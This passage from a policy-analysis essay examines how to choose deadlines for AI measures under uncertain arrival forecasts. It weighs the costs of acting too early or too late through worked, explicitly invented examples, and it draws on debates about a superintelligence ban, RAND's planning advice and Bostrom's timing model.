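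The problem is that this answer no longer depends on the forecast. A forecaster who gives AI an even chance of arriving by 2032 reaches the same deadline as one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance this century. A whistleblower law, a worldwide ban and a defence against asteroids would also get the same deadline as each other, provided each has some chance of preventing extinction. If two of these measures compete for the same officials, the calculation cannot rank them, because any plan that leaves some risk of extinction has an infinite expected cost. And if an early restriction itself carried a tiny chance of extinction, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, acting early and acting late would both have infinite expected costs, and the calculation could not choose between them. Sarma and colleagues make a less extreme version of the objection, that the argument from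 unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending if pushed far enough.

If the loss is very large but finite, the forecast and the cost of the measure still matter. In the invented table, where the hazard for 2027 is 4%, any loss worth more than 25 years of earliness means acting at once. Someone who put that hazard at 0.5% would reach the same conclusion only for losses worth more than 200 years.

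### Early percentiles lie close together

Under the cost-ratio rule, very different judgements about large ratios lead to similar dates. The next table extends the worked example.

| Cost of a late year ÷ cost of an early year | Best percentile | Date in the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80th | September 2045 |
| 1 | 50th | end of 2032 |
| 2 | 33rd | January 2031 |
| 4 | 20th | end of October 2029 |
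| 9 | 10th | end of 2028 |
| 19 | 5th | early March 2028 |
| 99 | 1st | end of March 2027 |

Raising the ratio of the cost of lateness to the cost of earliness from one to two makes the deadline almost two years earlier. Raising it from nine to nineteen, a slightly larger proportional change, makes the deadline only ten months earlier, because the early probability is concentrated in a few years. So a planner who is sure that lateness is much worse than earliness doesn't need to know exactly how much worse. If the true ratio is nine, aiming for the fifth percentile instead of the tenth raises the expected cost by 2%, while aiming for the median raises it by 76%.

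Forecasters' own distributions behave similarly, to different degrees. Changing the ratio from one to nine moves the deadline by only three years under the Kokotajlo forecast that Forethought published, but by about nine years under Ord's. A planner who trusts Ord's forecast therefore has much more reason to study the costs before choosing.

Ten months is a small part of a distribution that runs to 2106, but it may still move a deadline from one legislative session to the next.

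### What the rules leave out

Both rules assume that planners set the date once, using a forecast that does not change. Fosgerau and Karlström say explicitly that their commuter knows the spread of journey times and learns nothing by waiting. AI planners learn as they wait, because forecasts change from quarter to quarter and new test results arrive.

The best fixed date can be a poor plan when better information is on its way. Suppose again that the loss equals fifteen years of earliness, and that a test at the end of 2027 will show whether AI will arrive before 2033. Planners who can adopt the measure overnight should wait for the result, then adopt it at once if the answer is yes and drop it if the answer is no. Their expected cost is about 9.3 units, compared with 12.1 for the best fixed date. No real test is that informative, and few real measures can be adopted that quickly.

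The rules can also give a date that nobody can meet. A measure with a four-year lead time that starts at the end of 2026 is ready at the end of 2030, the 33rd percentile in the invented table. For this measure, the decision is to start now at every cost ratio above about two.

Finally, the rules rest on the assumption that the deadline cannot affect the arrival date. Noland and Small relax the equivalent assumption for traffic by letting ordinary congestion depend on when the commuter leaves. In the example with a ten-minute standard deviation, the optimal chance of lateness falls from 17% to 14% if leaving ten minutes later adds a minute of congestion, and rises to 20% if it removes a minute. By the same logic, planners should aim earlier if companies would use a period without rules to speed up, and can aim later if AI development is slowing anyway.

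Announcing a deadline can also change what people do. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about growth in the number of transistors on a chip and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. An official AI deadline could likewise steer investment or prompt companies to release systems before the rules apply.

Some measures are meant to move the arrival date. In Gan's numerical scenario, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can slow it to as long as 30 months. Each policy then has its own distribution of arrival dates, so the regulator has no single forecast from which to read a percentile and has to compare whole policies.

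## Why do some argue for the tenth percentile?

In *AGI x-risk timelines*, posted on an effective altruism forum, Greg Colbourn (2022) argued that forecasters should lead with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because that date is the real deadline for learning how to make such systems safe. A January 2026 update, *AI Risk timelines*, applied the deadline to a more drastic measure, a global treaty banning superintelligence.

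The argument is that AGI puts everything at risk, including all future generations, and that preparation has to be finished before AGI arrives because AGI would soon lead to something too powerful to stop. With that much at stake, proponents say, planners should set the deadline at the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Forecasts put that date in 2026, so on this view the deadline has come. Adapting a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Colbourn argues that if astronomers saw a possible alien spacecraft and gave it a 10% chance of landing this year, humanity would do far more than it is now doing about AI.

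Neither post explains why the threshold is 10%. Under the cost-ratio rule, 10% implies a ratio of nine to one. Anyone who thinks everything is at stake should use a far higher ratio, which would make the deadline even earlier. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* also argues from the stakes, and it requires only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Colbourn seems to use 10% as a rough marker. In 2022 the commenter Stefan Schubert objected that a forecast of more than 10% within fourteen years did not support a claim about ten years. Colbourn replied that the forecast implied about 6 or 7% within ten years, which would hardly change what to do.

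### Was 2026 the 10% date?

Colbourn took the date from a web page that combines forecasts from Metaculus with those of two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. The page's 80% interval for AGI began in 2027, which left a 10% chance that AGI would arrive earlier.

A commenter, fergusq, objected that the underlying questions do not describe a dangerous system. The easier Metaculus question asks for a single system that passes a version of the Turing test, resolves ambiguous sentences, does well on a school-leavers' mathematics exam and learns an old video game. Colbourn replied that a system able to do all four would have to be general enough to do much else, including AI research. But fergusq answered that a company could train one neural network on exactly those tasks, and it might be good at nothing else. Colbourn accepted this and added that nobody seemed to be doing it.

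The date also depends on which question is used. Later in 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave the easier system a 25% chance of arriving by late September 2026, but they gave the stricter one a 25% chance only by March 2028. Colbourn's date was therefore reasonable for the easier system but probably too early for the stricter one.

Both sides of this exchange agreed that the milestone worth forecasting is AI that does AI research as well as the best people at the leading companies, though Colbourn worried that by the time anyone could confirm its arrival, the point of no return might have passed. The objection was a fair criticism of the evidence Colbourn cited. But Lifland and colleagues have since forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which comes close to this better milestone, and their date is about as early.

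Some critics reject the forecasts altogether. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, arguing that current systems learn too slowly and that scaling will not fix this. A commenter on *AI Risk timelines* put the chance by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000 and complained that many inputs to *AI 2027* were its authors' guesses. Colbourn replied that the 10% came from thousands of forecasters, and asked whether the commenter's reasoning was driven by a wish to avoid distress. The first reply has some weight. The second does not bear on whether the commenter is right, and a sceptic could just as easily question campaigners' motives.

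A planner does not have to decide who is right, however. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the situation to an airliner that 30% of experts expect to explode. The experts' disagreement would not persuade anyone to board. The same reasoning applies to the invented table of arrival chances. Suppose a planner gives that forecaster only an even chance of being right, and expects no arrival before 2036 if the forecaster is wrong. The tenth percentile then moves from the end of 2028 to the end of October 2029. If the planner gives the forecaster only a 30% chance, it moves to January 2031. It moves beyond 2035 only if the planner is at least about 84% sure that the sceptics are right.

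Ord makes a similar point in the Forethought essay with a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't assume the volcano will stay quiet just because experts find that credible too. Ord also argues that governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't do so until AI is already changing the world, when only hurried and blunt responses remain. The jump in forecasts after METR's November study is a partial exception because the evidence arrived in advance, but it mostly showed that planners had less time.

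The volcano example is a good argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one for any particular response. The same 20% chance of an eruption might justify marking evacuation routes at once but not emptying the town for a year, depending on what an eruption would destroy and how burdensome each response would be.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

The expected loss depends on both the probability that AGI arrives and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on the 2026 post, doubted that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving that year, and also that it had more than a 10% chance of leading to doom if it did. In the 2022 post, Colbourn first wrote that most people working on AI safety would put the second probability above 50%. After Rohin Shah commented that this was wrong, Colbourn replaced the claim with a survey median of 30% for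 existential risk from AI that does not do what its deployers intended. The 2026 version says only that most estimates are uncomfortably high.

If AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the risk from AI arriving by then is 3%. That figure does not give a new percentile, because the deadline still depends on when AI arrives. The chance of catastrophe affects how much is lost if a measure comes late. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives without the measure, r the share of that chance the measure would remove, and D the damage. The avoidable loss, K in the hazard-rate rule, is then p × r × D, and planners should act at once if this year's chance of arrival times K exceeds the measure's yearly cost.

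Two made-up measures show how much depends on p. Take the invented forecaster's 4% chance of arrival in 2027, and a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. An inspectorate whose yearly burden is as bad as losing 1,000 lives, and which would remove a tenth of the risk, is worth having now if p is above

1,000 / (0.04 × 0.1 × 800,000,000) ≈ 0.03%

A worldwide ban might remove half the risk, but by delaying medical advances it might lead to the loss of the equivalent of a million lives a year. By the same calculation, the ban is justified only if p is above about 6%. This threshold falls to about 0.6% if the catastrophe would kill everyone, and much further if future generations count, as Colbourn thinks they should.

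Published estimates of p fall both above and below 6%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Before the event, which was held at Harvard, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, presumably because people who are worried about AI are more likely to attend. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, though no forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

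In 2022 Colbourn wished for a survey that asked for the chance of doom if AGI came in a given early year. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June that asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. So early arrival is more dangerous as well as less likely, which is a further reason to give the early tail extra weight.

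All of these numbers are judgments. There is no record of past AI catastrophes on this scale from which to calculate a rate, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from 10–20%, by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and many have no time frame. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

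The word "catastrophe" also covers very different losses. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These losses are far smaller than the loss of everything, so a planner who used those percentages for p would have to use a much smaller D.

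None of the estimates gives r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove. Sarma and colleagues point out in their review for RAND that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a given action would change it. The lack of an estimate for r matters most for the treaty, because Colbourn assumes that a ban would work if it came in time.

### Does preparation have to be finished before arrival?

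The first version of the 2026 post went straight from AGI to extinction. After fergusq objected, Colbourn added that AGI would automate AI research and so quickly produce superintelligence, which is what Colbourn expects to be lethal. Even if this took a couple of years, Colbourn wrote, the point of no return would probably come not long after AGI.

The length of that gap could move the deadline by years. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on AI, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that an AI able to make a century of technological progress in one year will arrive less than two years after AGI, and a 50% chance that it will arrive less than ten years after. If the invented table is a forecast for AGI, and the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 is at most 10% × 25%, or 2.5%, and the tenth percentile for superintelligence falls in about 2032.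 Metaculus forecasters expect a shorter gap, with a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also expect the danger to be spread over a long period. They put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, but only one percentage point of that falls before the end of 2030, and half falls after 2050. If they are right, a measure that comes a few years late could still prevent most of the harm.

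But choices that nobody can reverse after 2030 may cause deaths in 2060. A ban may have to come before AGI even if superintelligence arrives ten years later. Once several companies own AI that can do AI research, they have far more to lose from a ban, and governments would probably find a secret project harder to spot. The second step of Colbourn's argument is therefore plausible for the treaty, though it depends more on politics than on the speed of AI progress.

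### The argument from unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on extinction risk. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulation may be chaotic, and the United States may lose ground to countries with a clearer strategy. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that would have been useful anyway.

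They present this as a common argument, alongside the counterargument that premature rules can do harm. They conclude only that security and safety policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building testing capacity too soon. In their view, support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, and help for workers can respond to visible effects on jobs, as long as governments set up the systems for it in advance.

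Much of the imbalance in RAND's example comes from the choice of policy. A testing laboratory that opens ten years early can use the time to train staff and find faults, while a licensing system or ban that comes ten years early holds back products and research. The harm of being unprepared may be the same in both cases, but acting early does much more harm with a licensing system or ban, so the best percentile differs. RAND's version of the argument therefore supports an early date for laboratories more strongly than for the treaty that Colbourn wants.

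Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning with defence planning. The Pentagon does not wait for analysts to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan, or of another attack like that of 11 September 2001, before it prepares a response. Such events justify comprehensive plans even if they are unlikely, and planning for the harder case often produces tools that help in easier ones. The comparison is a good reason to have plans for AI arriving in 2027 or 2028. It is a weaker reason to set early deadlines, because armed forces can write a war plan without mobilising. Sarma and colleagues also advise officials to use forecasts to develop scenarios rather than optimise around single dates, which is different from setting a deadline at the tenth percentile.

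### Which measures are useless if late?

Colbourn's argument is strongest for measures that are useless once the date has passed. A ban on building superintelligence is the clearest case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a treaty and argues that it would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A treaty signed after one of them has built superintelligence would be too late to prevent it. Protection against model theft is similar, since a government cannot recall a copy that a rival state already holds.

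Pre-release testing is an intermediate case. Sarma and colleagues note that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. An inspectorate that opens a year too late misses that model and any others built in the meantime, but can still catch later ones. Because each year of delay adds its own loss, the cost-ratio rule fits better than a single fixed loss. An early percentile is still likely to be right because an inspectorate is cheap.

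Other measures keep most of their value when they are late. Rules on who pays for damage can still protect future victims, and a reporting system can still record later incidents. Unemployment insurance that begins two years after mass layoffs comes too late for people who have already lost their savings, which is a serious harm, but it helps everyone who loses a job afterwards. A government might still decide that introducing the insurance late is two or three times as bad as introducing it early, which would put the deadline between the 25th and 33rd percentiles. To justify the tenth percentile, the government would need evidence about household savings and the speed of layoffs, because the risk of extinction has no bearing on when the payments should start.

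## What does acting too early cost?

People debating AI deadlines say much more about the harm of acting too late than too early, but the cost-ratio rule needs an estimate of both. A measure ready years before the milestone may regulate the wrong technology, commit a government before it knows enough, delay useful inventions, or damage its advocates' credibility. The evidence on these harms is patchy, and a ban risks far more of them than a testing laboratory does.

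### Rules for the wrong technology

Lawmakers can only write rules for the AI they know about. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set a system's duties by its intended use, with special rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement (Acemoglu and Lensman, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024). ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, has no single intended use because it can write essays, computer code and job references. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models.

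The later transformative AI arrives, the worse early measures are likely to fit it. In the essay for Forethought, Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and he expects the core technology to change a great deal again if transformative AI arrives in 2035. If it arrives late, a measure could even have the opposite of its intended effect. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Ord argues that by 2035 China will have had thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions may have helped it get ahead. He says the officials who drafted them considered this danger but were focused on shorter timelines.

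Sarma and colleagues list other harms that premature or badly designed rules could cause. Rich companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. Barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. Restrictions could severely limit defensive uses of today's AI, and researchers could abandon projects before anyone else hears of them. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so officials tend to give them less weight than vivid ones. If so, a planner who judges by intuition how much worse it is to act late than early will probably overestimate the difference and set the deadline too early.

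Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, but Galasso and Luo found that in a comparable field, medical implants, patenting fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible (cited in Gans 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). The extension was only a possibility, so a rule may reduce invention well before it applies. A government that announced a strict AI licensing law for 2028 could discourage projects in 2026.

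The figure does not transfer directly to AI. Patents are a rough measure of useful research, and the threat of lawsuits may frighten companies more than a requirement to submit models for testing would. Fear of harm can also redirect research. Gans cites other work by Galasso and Luo in which industry responded to safety concerns by developing risk-reducing technologies.

### Committing before the evidence is in

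Governments can usually wait for better information, and they give up that chance when they act. The International AI Safety Report, a review that independent experts write for governments, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks builds up slowly, so acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

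Economists have studied a similar choice since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examined when to develop a wilderness. If developed land later proves to have been more valuable untouched, nobody can restore it. Waiting therefore has extra value, because people can learn more before they commit. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

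With regulation, the argument works in both directions, as Pommeret and Prieur explain in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. A government cannot recover what it spends on a policy, which is a reason to regulate less or later. It also cannot undo some environmental damage, which is a reason to regulate more or sooner. For AI, the unrecoverable costs include the compliance systems that companies build and the research that they abandon. The irreversible harms include the theft of a dangerous model.

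An example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a government is considering a licensing law over two three-year periods. There is a 25% chance that AI models are dangerous enough to need licensing, and everyone will know whether they are by the end of the first period. Setting up the law costs 10 units, which can't be recovered. If the models are dangerous, not having the law in the second period causes 60 units of harm. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for three possible amounts of harm in the first period.

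| Harm in the first period without the law, if models are dangerous | Act now | Wait, then act only if models are dangerous | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | **4.5** | 17 |
| 30 | **10** | **10** | 22.5 |
| 50 | **10** | 15 | 27.5 |

In the top row, waiting costs less than half as much as acting now, because in three futures out of four the government learns that it does not need the law and saves the 10 units. A government that compared acting now only with never acting would pass the law at once, because never acting is much worse. In the bottom row, the harm the government would suffer while waiting outweighs the saving from waiting.

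If p is the chance that models are dangerous, S the sunk cost and H the first-period harm, acting now costs S and waiting costs p × (H + S). Acting now is therefore better when

p > S / (S + H)

This has the same form as the cost-ratio rule, with the sunk cost as the loss from acting too early and the irreversible harm as the loss from acting too late. If the government could recover half of the 10 units by repealing an unnecessary law, it should act now when the first-period harm exceeds 15 units, rather than 30. If instead it could later undo half of the harm, for example by compensating victims, the threshold would rise from 30 to 60.

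The economist Sims writes that in environmental policy the sunk costs often matter more than the irreversible damage, and re-examines that result for the case of a tipping point. AI takeover looks much more like a tipping point than like ordinary pollution, where each year of delay adds a little damage. The environmental result is therefore better evidence about rules on everyday AI products than about measures against takeover.

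### How much would society learn by waiting?

Waiting helps only if information arrives in the meantime. If the government in the example knew no more after three years than it does today, it would have suffered the first-period harm for nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

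Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, and each industry chooses when to switch. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes twenty years on average. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after forty, to about 3%.

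The best policy in the model is to let the technology spread slowly at first and faster later. If the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, and the formula implies that no industry should start adopting it for roughly the first 18 years. If it raises growth by 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption because a more capable technology can do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run benefits are larger.

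These figures depend on strong assumptions: that a disaster does between one and five times as much damage as the technology produces, that half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and that it improves at the same pace even if nobody adopts it. In practice, AI companies need customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for research. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

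Gans instead assumes that people discover harms only when AI is in wide use, so a slow rollout also slows discovery. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit per period and, if it is harmful, also does 4 units of damage per period. A regulator who will learn nothing should allow it only if the chance of harm, p, is below 25%. If one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, the expected gain without discounting is 1 − 4p in the first period and 1 − p in the second. The total is positive when p is below 40%, so a regulator who thinks harm is 35% likely should allow the technology, accepting an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

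If the regulator can learn from the technology's use but cannot withdraw it, a partial rollout is best. With the same benefits and damage and a 20% chance of harm, that means allowing the technology in about two-thirds of the economy first, then everywhere if no harm appears. If the regulator could not learn from use, it would allow the technology everywhere at once.

The case for an early restriction therefore depends on what people can learn while it is in force. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, reaches this conclusion about pauses. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs and building materials, but less well where harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm or AI in schools. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first choose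 between releasing a system immediately and running a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

Learning from wide use doesn't help with a harm that nobody survives. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which regulators can respond to after they appear. For a model that might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, the useful information has to come from testing before release.

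A restriction can come too early to teach anyone much. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of AI slowdowns whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe. Thomas Larsen defended Plan A, the slowdown that *AI 2040* recommends, by replying that it allows fast progress until AI matches top human experts and only then calls for a pause. This answers Tabarrok's point about timing, but it also means that the agreement and the means of enforcing it have to be ready well before the pause begins.

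### Benefits that arrive late

If advanced AI would cure diseases, a measure that delays it means that some people die of diseases it would have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much delay is worth accepting on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people alive today.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with the roughly 40 years the average person has left today. If the only options were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing, and would fall to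 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

Launching later may be better than either option, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people have a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch and a much smaller chance m₁ after a successful one. Safety research reduces p, the chance that a launch kills everyone, at a continuous yearly rate r. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

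p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year (r = 0.105), then under the formula it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is 18.6%. The next table gives the best delay for several starting points.

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
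|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the optimal delay, and assuming that life after superintelligence would be much better shortens it. In other versions, safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

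The short delays in the table depend heavily on one simplification, a constant yearly chance of death of 1/40. That rate implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people with decades left to live are in little danger this year. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the launch threshold for 10% yearly progress falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to around ten years. The loss from delay is still large, but it is much less decisive than it appears in the table.

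The person-affecting premise, which leaves future generations out of Bostrom's calculation, matters even more. Colbourn's argument for the tenth percentile includes all of them. Bostrom does not claim that the omission is correct, and in 2003 he argued that if future generations count, reducing the risk of extinction could justify even very long delays. He also does not think that the 2026 analysis supports any particular policy by itself.

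The cost of acting too early depends on how much a measure slows AI down, not on how early it is ready. A testing laboratory that opens ten years early delays no cures. A ban on superintelligence that takes effect ten years before anyone could build it may delay them only a little, by discouraging research, provided that governments lift it in time. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but it would also weaken the protection if the danger lasted longer than the drafters expected.

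### When the named year passes quietly

Campaigners who name an early year risk their credibility if nothing happens by then. Ord warns that the public may dismiss both them and their wider community. Forecasters may intend the year as a median, but Ord thinks most listeners treat it as the date after which they can complain that the event has not happened.

If AI hasn't arrived by a forecast date, how much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on what listeners think the forecast was. Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and it doesn't arrive. A listener who was evenly split between believing that forecaster and believing a sceptic who gave it no chance should lower their confidence in the forecaster only from 50% to 47%. If the listener had thought the forecaster was 90% sure, it should fall to 9%. Planners who target the tenth percentile should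 expect the date to pass without AI arriving nine times out of ten, so they have more reason than others to explain that the date is a precaution.

A government that acts too early can also lose credibility. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. Even a measure that works can have this effect, because people may take a year without disasters as proof that it wasn't needed.

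Early calls for action on AI seem to have already made later ones less credible. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The companies did not pause. In 2026, Tabarrok dismissed the idea of a pause on the grounds that events had destroyed any credibility it once had. Another critic, Joshua Saxe, asked why people had not learned from the failed prediction by some AI researchers that AI would replace radiologists.

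These examples show that critics use past warnings against new ones, but not how many people the critics persuade. Tabarrok and Saxe may have been sceptical all along. Ord and Bostrom offer arguments but no measurements, so a planner can only guess how much damage acting too early does. Ord expects some of the damage to come in 2027, because so many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

Many critics of *AI 2040* object that superintelligence is not near, and that governments should not make large sacrifices to slow something that is already slow. Mowshowitz considers this in some ways the best objection to the plan. He replies that superintelligence is probably coming soon, as the leading AI companies also believe. But he accepts that anyone who disagrees should oppose the plan, and that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

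Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which of these worlds we live in. He remains open to a slowdown, but prefers to support work that would be worthwhile in both, such as better computer security and defences against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence came. He also doubts that the plan's benefits are obviously large enough for even a modest chance of superintelligence to justify it, because the plan would have real downsides whether or not superintelligence was on its way.

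## Is extra effort worth more if advanced AI comes early or late?

An inspector, a grant or a draft law may do far more or far less good if advanced AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2040. Leverage is the good that a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time. People who can start work today on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI comes early. Donors may have more if it comes in the mid-2030s, and some people working to make the future better in other ways may have more if it comes later still.

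Planners setting deadlines should consider how much good a measure would do in each possible future, as well as how probable that future is. If a measure would do three times as much good with a 2028 arrival of advanced AI as with a 2034 one, planners should multiply the probability of the 2028 arrival by three when weighing it against the 2034 one.

### Reading the percentile from a reweighted forecast

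To weight a forecast by leverage, planners multiply the probability of each period by their leverage in it, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. They then apply the cost-ratio rule to the new distribution. The rule still works because tripling all the costs in one future has the same effect on expected cost as making that future three times as likely.

The table does this for the invented forecaster. The early multipliers come from *Timelines to what?*, an essay on career choices. The late multipliers reverse them, for work that does the most good if AI comes late.

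| Arrival | Forecast | Early multiplier | Reweighted | Late multiplier | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 10% | 3 | 31% | 1/3 | 2% |
| 2029–2032 | 40% | 1 | 41% | 1 | 25% |
| 2033–2036 | 16% | 1 | 16% | 1 | 10% |
| After 2036 | 34% | 1/3 | 12% | 3 | 63% |
| **10th percentile** | end of 2028 | | October 2027 | | January 2030 |
| **Median** | end of 2032 | | August 2030 | | June 2041 |

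With the early multipliers, a planner who aims for the median should be ready by August 2030, which is the 29th percentile of the original forecast. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs the arguments on both sides without a calculation and suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile.

This method assumes that leverage changes the penalty for being early as well as the penalty for being late, which is often false. Inspectors' salaries, for example, are the same whether or not the inspectors turn out to be useful. If the early multipliers apply only to lateness, a planner who thinks being a year late is as bad as being a year early in 2029–2036 should be ready by October 2031 instead of August 2030. If the planner thinks being a year late is nine times as bad, the date moves only from October to November 2027. A planner who has already raised the penalty for lateness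 because early AI is more dangerous should leave that danger out of the multiplier to avoid counting it twice.

### Arrival dates and decision dates

*Timelines to what?* recommends forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. It starts from the views of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five in a comment on Ord's essay. *Timelines to what?* converts these to September 2028 and March 2031.

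Greenblatt places the important decisions later, with about 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Kokotajlo's point of no return suggests that earlier decisions matter more, since it may come years before the milestone. The two views are compatible if the chance to prevent a takeover ends early, but people who have avoided one still face large decisions about how to use AI.

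Applying the early multipliers to Greenblatt's four figures gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The essay uses these figures to decide whether someone should start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 if it would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the degree, they work through three periods with a total of 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. With it, they miss the first period but get 1.4 × 45 = 63 points from the other two, so the degree is slightly better. If the first period counts triple, skipping the degree gets 90 points against 63, so they should start work immediately.

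A government faces the same choice when it decides whether to open an inspectorate now with half-trained staff or train them for two years first. In this example, starting now is better if effort in the early period is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later effort.

The multiplier of three has weak support. It comes from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at a grant-making organisation. The essay acknowledges that the numbers may be totally wrong and that the arguments for higher figures seem about as good as those for lower ones.

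### Why early arrival may give more leverage

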